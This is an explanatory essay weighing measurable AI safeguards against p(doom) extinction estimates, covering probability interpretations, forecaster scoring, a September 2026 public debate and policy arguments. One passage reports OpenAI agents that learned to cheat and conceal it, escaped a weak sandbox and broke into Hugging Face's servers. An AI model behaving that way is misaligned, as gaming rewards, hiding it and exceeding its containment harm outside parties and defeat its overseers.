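# Measurable safeguards versus probability estimates for catastrophic AI risk

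## What is being compared, and why it became a public dispute

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of very large harm, from mass casualties to human extinction. The companies that build the most capable AI systems and the ministries that oversee those companies have a limited number of people to work on this risk, and must decide how to use their time. These people could estimate how likely a catastrophe is and use that estimate to guide all other decisions, from next year's budget to whether to build the next system. Or they could find out which protective measures work and improve the ones that don't.

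A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that prevents or limits harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon, a limit on who may use a system, or a plan for the first hours after something goes wrong. A safeguard test is a repeatable trial that measures how often a safeguard fails or how much effort it takes to make it fail. If testers send a filter 1,000 disguised requests for help with a pathogen and 40 get through, the filter's failure rate is 4%. Engineers can change the filter and repeat the trial to see whether the rate falls, without taking a view on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

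Estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe is stranger work, because it isn't obvious what the resulting number would measure.

### What a probability means for an event that has never happened

Most everyday risk figures come from counting past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's chance of crashing from the share of similar drivers who crashed. Statisticians call the group of similar cases a reference class. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, and argue that extinction by AI has no reference class. One could count the deaths that AI has caused so far and draw a trend line. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal expects that this would yield a very low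 probability of extinction, but one that applied to present technology and not the future systems that people worry about.

A probability can also come from a model of how something works. In Conan Doyle's *The Adventure of the Six Napoleons*, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds because he knows that a jewel is inside one of six busts of Napoleon and that the burglar is searching them methodically. Similarly, scientists can estimate the chance of asteroid impacts larger than any on record because they have observed thousands of small ones and can model how frequency falls as energy rises. Narayanan and Kapoor give both examples in *AI as Normal Technology*. They doubt that the method carries over to AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and governance, because no one has a reliable equation for either.

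The remaining interpretation is degree of belief, in which a probability describes the person who holds it. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of a coin that has landed but is hidden under someone's hand. The coin is already heads or tails, so "50% heads" expresses only the ignorance of the person who hasn't looked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic definition, which the mathematician Bruno de Finetti stated in terms of bets. A person's degree of belief in an event is *p* if *p* units is the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. For example, someone who believes in an event to degree 10% regards 10 pence as a fair price for a bet that pays a pound.

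Betting on human extinction is awkward because nobody would be alive to collect. One fix is to ask what price a person would consider fair, without placing an actual bet. A greater difficulty is that the definition requires little of a person's degrees of belief except that they be consistent with each other. If she gave 10% to extinction by AI before 2036 and 5% to extinction from any cause before 2036, a clever opponent could sell her a set of bets that would lose money whatever happened. Orthodox followers of de Finetti add only a rule for revising beliefs on new evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this permits beliefs that "we would normally call crazy". The philosopher Frank Ramsey wanted a stricter standard. He thought that if someone habitually judges yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, the best strength for that belief is the share of yellow toadstools that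 really are unwholesome, but no one can run that check on extinction.

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The French-language Canadian paper L'Express cites a *New York Times* article in tracing the term to a Boston programmer in 2009, and credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with making it popular. "Extinction estimate" is a wider term for any numerical probability of AI-caused extinction, whether from a person, a survey, a forecasting panel or a model.

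### Expected harm and residual risk

Expected harm connects probabilities and safeguards. It is the probability or yearly frequency of an event multiplied by the harm the event would do. In an invented example, a certain kind of AI-assisted attack has a 1 in 500 chance of happening in any given year and would kill 50,000 people. The expected harm is 0.002 × 50,000, or 100 deaths a year, although in nearly every year nobody dies. If a company installs a filter that stops nine in ten such attacks, and attackers find no way around it, expected harm falls to 10 deaths a year. That figure is a measure of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

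A safeguard test can provide evidence for the "nine in ten" figure, but not for the 1 in 500 chance of an attack or the 50,000 deaths. If the true chance of an attack were 1 in 50,000, the filter would still remove nine-tenths of the expected harm, but it would prevent 0.9 expected deaths a year instead of 90. A company choosing the better of two equally priced filters against the same attack can ignore this difference, but a ministry has to consider it when deciding what the filter is worth.

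### Four decisions

Much of the quarrel over p(doom) comes from treating several decisions as one.

An official first has to decide whether to care about AI catastrophe at all. Extinction estimates bear on this decision more directly than safeguard tests do, and a rough estimate is enough. A reader replying to Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* remarked that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is trying to lower the chance by a few orders of magnitude. Even so, people interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who recount this in *AI as Normal Technology*, would reserve the term "techno-optimist" for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

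The size of the probability estimate does matter when deciding how much to spend. The textbook method is to weight the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total. With eight billion lives at stake, a 1% chance of extinction comes to 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. Either would justify a large budget, but the first would justify a larger one. The official also needs to know how much the spending would reduce the risk. A reader of AI as Normal Technology illustrated this with asteroids. If humanity were certain to deflect any asteroid on a collision course, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be about zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that deflection was unnecessary. For asteroids, one can at least calculate what the risk would be without human effort and compare. That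 baseline is hard to define for AI, because companies normally make their systems more controllable as part of making them saleable.

P(doom) is of little help in deciding which safeguard to fund first. Two people who put it at 1% and 20% may well want the same faulty filter repaired. Tim Harford, writing in the *Financial Times* on 23 September 2026, retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even if the forecast was accurate, it didn't help them, because they needed to know whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles. Safeguard tests are much more useful for deciding what to fund, at least when comparing measures against the same danger. To choose between a filter against one danger and a containment system against another, an organisation also needs some idea of which danger is more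 likely. That is still a probability judgement, though a much narrower one than p(doom).

The last decision is when to stop or when to release. A developer with a finished system needs to know whether its safeguards hold, and tests are the natural evidence for that. It also needs to know whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which requires an estimate of the risk and a limit to compare it with, so the developer needs both tests and estimates. This estimate covers particular ways one system could cause harm, not the probability of human extinction. Extinction estimates are used mostly when people propose to halt AI development as a whole.

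### September 2026

AI researchers had traded p(doom) figures for years without much public notice. On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", but he gave no percentage. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that the post had more than 125 million views.

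Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the percentage the next day. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.) Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the likelihood at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* noted that this was his own view and not a company estimate, and that he rated the risk from present models as low. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Hubinger's figure is only a lower bound, so it is consistent with an estimate of 11% or 60%.

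The BBC's *Newsnight* then asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, whether he put the odds of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than one in ten (NDTV Profit, *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable*, 2026). Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that it would be "very foolish" to assume 1%, and that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*).

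Older figures soon joined these two in what the newsletter Hegemon called a bidding war. Elon Musk's figure comes from a March 2024 debate, which Liberal.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reported. eWeek's *AI p(doom) Debate*, from June 2025, includes a figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Eleftheros Typos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* includes the number Hinton gave BBC radio in December 2024. These figures do not all concern the same event or the same period, though they look alike in a list.

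| Person | Date | Figure | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade |
| Hinton | September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | a decade, from the interviewer's question |
| Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | catastrophic consequences for humanity | 30 years, from the headline |
| Musk | March 2024 | about 10% or 20% | AI ends humanity | none |
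| Amodei | June 2025 (press report) | 10–25% | "species-wide catastrophe", on eWeek's definition | none |

Musk's figure is hardly a separate estimate, since he offered it in agreement with Hinton. Hinton's own number has barely changed, while the period attached to it has shrunk from decades to one decade. That would imply a much higher yearly risk if the periods were Hinton's, but they seem to come partly from journalists. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that his horizon has shortened from 30–50 years to perhaps ten or fewer. The headline ties this to extinction, but Hinton does not name the event in the words quoted.

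Hubinger's estimate also changed as it spread. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* says "within the next decade" in the article but "this decade" in the summary above it. The Irish Times moved the deadline to 2030 and credited the forecast to a "whistleblower", while L'Express attributed it to Coxon by name. The shorter deadline more than doubles the implied annual risk. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, while the same risk spread from September 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year.

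Some coverage of the episode focused less on the number than on safeguards and the effects of such forecasts. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* treated Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no sufficient plan as the alarming part, and questioned whether safeguards could keep pace with more autonomous systems. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who had just published a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that attention to such forecasts could itself raise the risk, because frightened people hand over power in exchange for a promise of safety. Harford asked whether the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) figures was a way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them. He also wondered whether the tweet had struck a nerve because it came after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In October Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in AI as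 Normal Technology under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*.

### Three positions

People who put safeguards first think organisations should base decisions on what they can test and improve, and should not justify burdensome policies with extinction estimates that nobody can check. Those who put probabilities first think every choice about priorities already assumes how likely the various harms are, so it is better to state that judgement as a number and hold its author accountable for it. A combined approach uses test results to inform estimates of particular harms, and uses those estimates to decide how strong the safeguards must be.

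Few people hold either view without qualification. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using extinction estimates as a basis for public policy, but they don't object to them as an academic pursuit, and they allow that companies may find them useful. Narayanan advises a panel of experts that makes forecasts about AI, and in AI as Normal Technology he calls the effort extremely valuable. Molly Hickman, a technical product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered their original essay with *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She defends probabilities because they let people see who has been right about AI progress, and she recommends them as a complement to scenario planning and qualitative prediction.

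## The case for putting testable safeguards first

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using p(doom) to justify laws because people cannot opt out of a law the way they can decline a bet. AI as Normal Technology argues that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. An official who imposes a restriction because of a probability therefore has to explain where the probability came from, and only the forecaster can supply that explanation. The paper's example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Such a restriction would take something valuable from particular companies and researchers to avert a danger that may not exist, and they are entitled to an explanation.

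### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster could support a probability estimate with past cases, a theory or her own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that having a reference class is a matter of degree. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, for example, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that one could still compare an exit to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps anyone resolve the main sources of uncertainty, which are whether superintelligent AI is possible and whether its makers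 would lose control of it.

Theory doesn't provide a better basis for estimating the risk. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, and then assume a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions were right, they would only help predict when such a system will arrive, not whether people could control it.

The remaining basis for estimating catastrophic AI risk is judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and skilled forecasters estimated such risks and tried to persuade each other. Their estimates differed by orders of magnitude, but Narayanan and Kapoor found the written reasons more revealing than the numbers. In one scenario, AI lowered global temperatures because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wiped out humanity. In another, AI looked for resources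 in space and left the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of speculation but object to treating it as special knowledge, since anyone can do it.

### Why a good track record doesn't help

A forecaster who can't explain her estimate might still point to a long record of accurate predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Few people would start preparing for aliens if someone good at predicting elections said they would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that a record mostly of ordinary events provides almost no evidence of skill at predicting rare ones.

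Suppose two forecasters, F and G, answer questions about events whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of ten thousand. This error is hard to detect from their scores. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened, F needs on the order of a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, F needs about a trillion.

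The numbers are so large because G's fault affects only the questions that fall below her floor, ε (here 0.01), and these are only a fraction ε of the total. F's average advantage on those questions under the logarithmic rule is of order ε, so over all questions it is of order ε², or about one ten-thousandth of a point. Luck affects the scores far more. Their variance is about 0.1 per question, so an average over N questions has a random error of about √(0.1/N). For that error to shrink well below ε², N must be of order 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, F's overall advantage is only of order ε³, so N rises to order 1/ε⁶.

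These totals assume that F and G answer different questions, so luck on everyday events can hide the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, they would score the same on every event above 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those questions would concern events below 1%, and about five of those events would happen. The argument still holds, because nobody can list 1,000 possible catastrophes and wait for five of them to happen.

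Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that extinction estimates are too high. One reason is that people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting. Another is that the logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so they infer that an unsure forecaster will report the high end of her range. This inference is weaker than the rest of the argument because, as they note, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of her range. If she thinks 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, she should report 0.37%. That is close to the top of her range, but it is also the right figure for calculating expected harm.

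They still favour forecasts of how AI performs on realistic tasks and how it affects jobs and the economy, because these outcomes can be observed often enough to show who predicts them well. In the preface to the October 2026 reissue in AI as Normal Technology, they add that they don't suspect forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They are writing for the officials who hear p(doom) figures, and they don't expect to stop safety advocates from using those figures.

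### Failures that engineers can see and repair

The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) offers officials who set p(doom) aside an alternative, which is to trace the actual path to a disaster and check the assumptions behind any number attached to it. Its two writers spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from predictions of apocalypse. In their account of the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's training had rewarded undetected cheating, so its agents had learned to cheat and cover it up. The company then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured sandbox (an enclosed environment for keeping software away from outside systems). It had also deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products.

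Each item on that list is something a particular team did and could do differently. Engineers can change what the training rewards, close the hole in the sandbox, and run the agents again to see whether they still get out. They can't fix a specific fault in response to a p(doom) of 10%. The two writers liken such trials to test flights, in which pilots push a prototype to extremes to find out when it will fail. The comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should, because test pilots try to avoid harming people on the ground, while these agents broke into another company's servers. Still, it explains why engineers value a failure they can reproduce.

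The same writers think extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. They cite a 2025 RAND Corporation study of ways AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world doesn't have enough usable warheads to kill everyone, although hundreds of millions might die, perhaps billions. An official who ranked dangers by their contribution to p(doom) would put nuclear war near the bottom.

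In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) makes the political case for testable safeguards. She argues that a legislature can require a company to fix a specific, observable failure without first deciding whether superintelligence is coming, and that regulators can hold firms to measurable standards instead of collecting pledges to prevent doomsday. People who will never agree on the chance of extinction can still agree that financial models should resist manipulation and that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. She proposes mandatory tests of how systems hold up under attack and a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation.

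Kasirzadeh also points out that much of this work already exists. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few explicitly discussed extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a specific way to reduce some risk. The review shows what researchers were working on, but not whether their methods would prevent a catastrophe. It also leaves out the blog posts and unreviewed papers where much of the argument about extinction takes place.

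Carissa Véliz objects that predictions draw attention away from the people who are making the future. In The Irish Times, she writes that predictions are guesses and that what people want influences what they expect. In her words, "the future doesn't get predicted – it gets produced". A p(doom) figure can make extinction sound like a natural event, when it would result from decisions by identifiable companies. Predictions can also serve the person who makes them, though a forecaster with a motive may still be right. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story from Véliz's book about an astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute. When the king asked the astrologer to predict his own death, the astrologer saved his life by replying that he would die three days before the king.

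### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own programme in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people still in control. Because officials can't be sure of this, Narayanan and Kapoor want them to favour policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind those policies prove wrong. Most of their recommendations aim at resilience, a system's capacity to absorb harm and keep working.

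They illustrate the approach with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. An attacker might use AI to scan social media profiles, pick a target and write the message. None of these steps is malicious in itself, and a model cannot determine from a request for a persuasive email whether it is for marketing or fraud. They conclude that the main defences belong at later stages of the attack, in email scanners, browser warnings and staff training, which work no matter who or what wrote the email.

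Narayanan and Kapoor think most resilience measures will help however AI turns out. Some protect institutions, such as a free press. Others build knowledge and capacity, for example by funding research on AI risks or hiring technical experts into government. More direct measures include early warning systems, mandatory incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, more cautiously, encouraging open model releases and making AI widely available to defenders, though they concede these steps could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

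Not all of this can be tested, since no trial can measure how often a free press fails. Kapoor and Narayanan make more concrete proposals in another paper, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They want experts to use AI to attack the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and report the weaknesses they find. To guard against biological attack, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They also want trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI, to find the gaps in these defences. Officials could test the screening by placing disguised orders and counting how many get through.

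Kapoor and Narayanan's historical example is automated bug-finding. For years, free tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use these tools, but so could defenders, who also had better access to their own systems. Governments did not need to ban the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rougher, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth either.

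Supporters of putting testable safeguards first don't rule out precaution, but they ask for stronger justification the more a measure restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that didn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. Resilience measures usually do none of these things, so they can win support from people with very different expectations. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence for this. Kapoor wrote it with people from the opposing camp, whose AI 2027 scenario has AI overtaking humans within a few years. Despite their different forecasts, the two sides agreed that developers should be open about their systems and submit to independent audits, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that nobody should let AI improve itself unmonitored.

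Agreement hasn't produced much action, however. As of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal measures in the United States, even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame the government's difficulty with ordinary policymaking.

### Uncertainty cuts both ways

A reader of the 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology accepted that extinction forecasts are unreliable, but asked why Narayanan and Kapoor were so confident in the other direction. They had written that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a policy raises it. Narayanan and Kapoor had also asked for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

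Critics who scrutinise high risk estimates more than low ones have their best defence in the burden of proof. Advocates use high estimates to justify restricting other people, and the critics would also want to scrutinise a low estimate if someone used it to justify restrictions. On this view, a critic only needs to point out that nobody has shown the risk to be large, and doesn't have to show that it is small.

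They also argue, without giving numbers, that restrictions could backfire. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, many products will depend on the same model and share its flaws, much as computers around the world shared the Microsoft Windows flaws that worms exploited in the 2000s. A single leaked model could also defeat the restrictions.

These replies justify a refusal to restrict AI, but they do not show that restrictions are "likely" to increase the risk. That prediction concerns an unprecedented situation and has no better reference class than p(doom) does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. This must also apply to the policies they favour, most clearly to open releases. If AI turns out to be harder to control than they expect, they want governments to be ready to change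 course, but no government can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

If a government bears the burden of justifying restrictions to AI developers, it also owes an explanation to the people it leaves at risk by not imposing them. Developers may reasonably object to the burden of a ban on open models, but everyone else may also reasonably object to the risk that releasing a dangerous model would impose on them. Véliz, a critic of p(doom), told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk from AI aren't the ones making the decisions.

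### The unstated number

People who decline to state a probability still have to act, and their actions may imply one. Suppose a rule would do as much harm as 10,000 deaths but cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With eight billion lives at stake, an official who decides by expected harm should reject the rule only if she thinks the risk is below 1 in 80,000.

The critics of p(doom) do hint at their own expectations. At the start of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that they haven't tried to quantify probabilities but are describing what they see as the median outcome, which is itself a loose statement of probability. They have also written that if they believed human-level AI was very likely before 2040, they would support making its safe arrival a global priority. So their policy depends on how likely they think human-level AI is by then. Véliz thinks predictions of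 AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless", yet she judges the lower ones to be probably closer to the truth.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to at least part of this objection. Nobody can infer a single p(doom) from the government's refusal to adopt the rule. The refusal implies a 1-in-80,000 risk only if the government decides by expected harm and believes that the rule would work. The government might instead think that the rule oversteps its authority, a harm that nobody knows how to quantify, or doubt that the rule would reduce the risk at all.

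But some judgement of likelihood remains, since doubting that a rule would work means judging how likely it is to work. And few people would stand by the principle about authority if they thought extinction was as likely as not, so those who do presumably think the risk is much lower.

The most important unstated forecast is about how fast AI will improve. Testing and repair work well when failures are survivable and there is time to learn from them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that within two to ten years AI will start to improve itself in a loop, producing models so capable that today's judgements about what AI can't do would no longer matter. Kasirzadeh answers a related worry, that present-day fixes won't scale to superintelligence, by pointing out that safety engineering has always been incremental. Aircraft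 inspections, for example, grew into today's strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. But the AI Futures Project argues that there may not be decades to learn, so anyone who relies mainly on testing and repair is assuming that its forecast is wrong.

### A weak claim and a strong one

Critics of p(doom) may mean that governments should not base policy on extinction estimates or, more strongly, that nobody should estimate the probability of harm from AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor defend only the weaker claim, although phrases like "feelings dressed up as numbers" can suggest the stronger one.

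Their arguments don't support the strong claim. AI-assisted fraud happens often enough that forecasters can count cases and use them as a reference class. Forecasters can also build a record on moderately large losses. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. The smaller losses are observable, and Harford thinks they might well teach us about the larger ones. The argument from legitimacy applies to a state that restricts people, not to a hospital that estimates which of its systems an attacker is most likely to hit.

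Estimates can be worth making even for an event that has never happened. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, argues that talk of extinction distorts decisions because almost any sacrifice seems tolerable by comparison. It recommends examining likelihood more carefully. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it, and the first bomb test went ahead in 1945. AI researchers have no comparable physics to calculate with, but the example shows that a lack of precedent is not enough reason to stop estimating.

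Narayanan and Kapoor use the asteroid YR4 as an example in *AI as Normal Technology*. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative in the same sense, because more research could show whether the true risk is zero. That is a reason to do the research, and a provisional estimate can help make the case for it, as long as nobody mistakes the estimate for a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept expected-value reasoning about pandemics, which they think shows how badly governments have underprepared.

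Even the weak claim is more convincing as an argument against bans than against research funding. A ban on open models restricts what particular people can do, and they are entitled to a better reason than someone else's probability estimate. Funding research on AI risks costs each taxpayer a little and forbids nothing, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to fund more of it.

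## The case that priorities cannot be set without probabilities

A government that takes Narayanan and Kapoor's advice and funds research on AI risks still has to divide the money. A pound spent on screening DNA orders can't also go to containing AI agents, and both compete with hospitals and flood defences. Narayanan and Kapoor open their essay in AI as Normal Technology by granting that governments must prioritise, and they point out that governments don't worry much about extinction by alien invasion. The obvious reason is that an invasion is very unlikely, which is a judgement of probability. People who put probabilities first think every budget rests on judgements like this one, and that officials should state these judgements so others can challenge them.

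### Judgements that officials can't avoid

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, applies an argument by the economist Milton Friedman to government agencies. Friedman thought we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every event, whatever they say. A New Yorker who takes the subway to work tomorrow must think the chance of a terrorist attack on it is tiny, even if she insists that nobody can put a number on it. She has to decide how to get to work even if she refuses to bet on an attack. An agency is in the same position when experts warn that a new technology might cause a catastrophe, because doing nothing is also a decision. Phillips-Robins complains that US agencies tend to do nothing and give no reasons. When he wrote, no agency had published a cost-benefit assessment of regulating misaligned AI or of preventing bioterrorist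 attacks.

We can infer less from the New Yorker's commute than Friedman suggests. It shows that she thinks the risk is too low to keep her at home, but not whether she puts it at one in a million or one in a billion. People's behavior usually shows only whether their estimate is above or below some threshold, though for many decisions that is all anyone needs to know.

In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman argues for stating probabilities as numbers instead of leaving others to infer them. She points out that people understand phrases like "very unlikely" in very different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. They had also called for policies compatible with a range of risk estimates, and she asks which range. Both questions are fair, and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doesn't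 answer them.

Hickman then imagines two people, a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic would raise her estimate to one in a thousand, but the other person would go only to 10.2%, because the sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and the other person 80%. The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. If she sees a 1% chance of an event that would raise her estimate to one in a thousand, her estimate today should be at least one in 100,000, ten times what she claims. Hickman's mistake helps her case, because nobody could have caught it if the two people had only said "almost certainly not" and "quite possibly".

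People can also track a probability as it changes. On 11 December 2021 Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Four days later, when about 100 people had answered, the combined forecast was 34%. It had reached 45% by 28 January and rose to 70% overnight on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is one well-chosen success, on a question that events settled within weeks, and it doesn't show that anyone can forecast extinction. But officials who rely on commentators who never give a number can't track a changing risk in this way.

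Hickman cares more about what might lead to a catastrophe, and how much risk a given official considers unacceptable, than about the spread of p(doom) figures. She doesn't think officials should study those figures closely. She follows the example of James Acton's work on nuclear escalation. Acton compares forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting a modern presidential election from the few US elections held before 1804. He still thinks it's useful to ask how the odds would change if, for example, Ukraine tried to retake Crimea, because a government can use the answer to decide which moves to be careful about.

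### Two safeguards and one budget

An organisation can't set priorities from test results alone. Suppose it can afford only one of two safeguards, X and Y, which cost the same. X protects against danger A and Y against danger B, and each danger would kill the same number of people. A has a 0.5% chance of happening in any given year, and tests show that X would halve that chance, removing 0.25 percentage points of risk. Tests also show that Y would cut the chance of B by a tenth, but the organisation can't work out whether that removes more risk than X without estimating how likely B is.

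X is the more effective safeguard, but the better purchase depends on how likely B is. X removes 0.25 percentage points of risk a year, while Y removes a tenth of B's probability. If B has a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, Y removes only 0.01 points and X is far better. If B has a 10% chance, Y removes 1 point and is four times as good as X. The two are equal when B's chance is 2.5%. More tests of X and Y wouldn't show which to buy, because neither test measures how likely B is.

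The organisation can choose between X and Y without knowing either probability exactly. X removes five times as large a share of its danger as Y does, so if A and B would do equal harm, Y is the better choice whenever B is more than five times as likely as A. If forecasters overstate both probabilities by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. If B would kill ten times as many people as A, Y is the better choice whenever B's probability is above 0.25%, half that of A.

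### Gambling with everyone's lives

Choosing between safeguards requires comparing the dangers, but to decide whether to run a risk at all, we need to know its actual size. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a family in a taxi. A canal bridge is starting to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. But if the chance of killing them were 1 in 10³⁰, Häggström wouldn't object, because crossing a street is more dangerous than that.

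Häggström, a mathematician, compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. He sees three differences: nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new model, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asked his passengers. He thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

He then looks for the highest acceptable risk. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected harm would be 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he doesn't conclude that a one-in-a-million risk is always forbidden, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm can lead to strange conclusions. The best-known case is Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God however unlikely his existence,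 because the possible reward is infinite. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn that if extinction counts as the loss of everyone who might ever live, preventing it is always everyone's top priority, whatever the odds.

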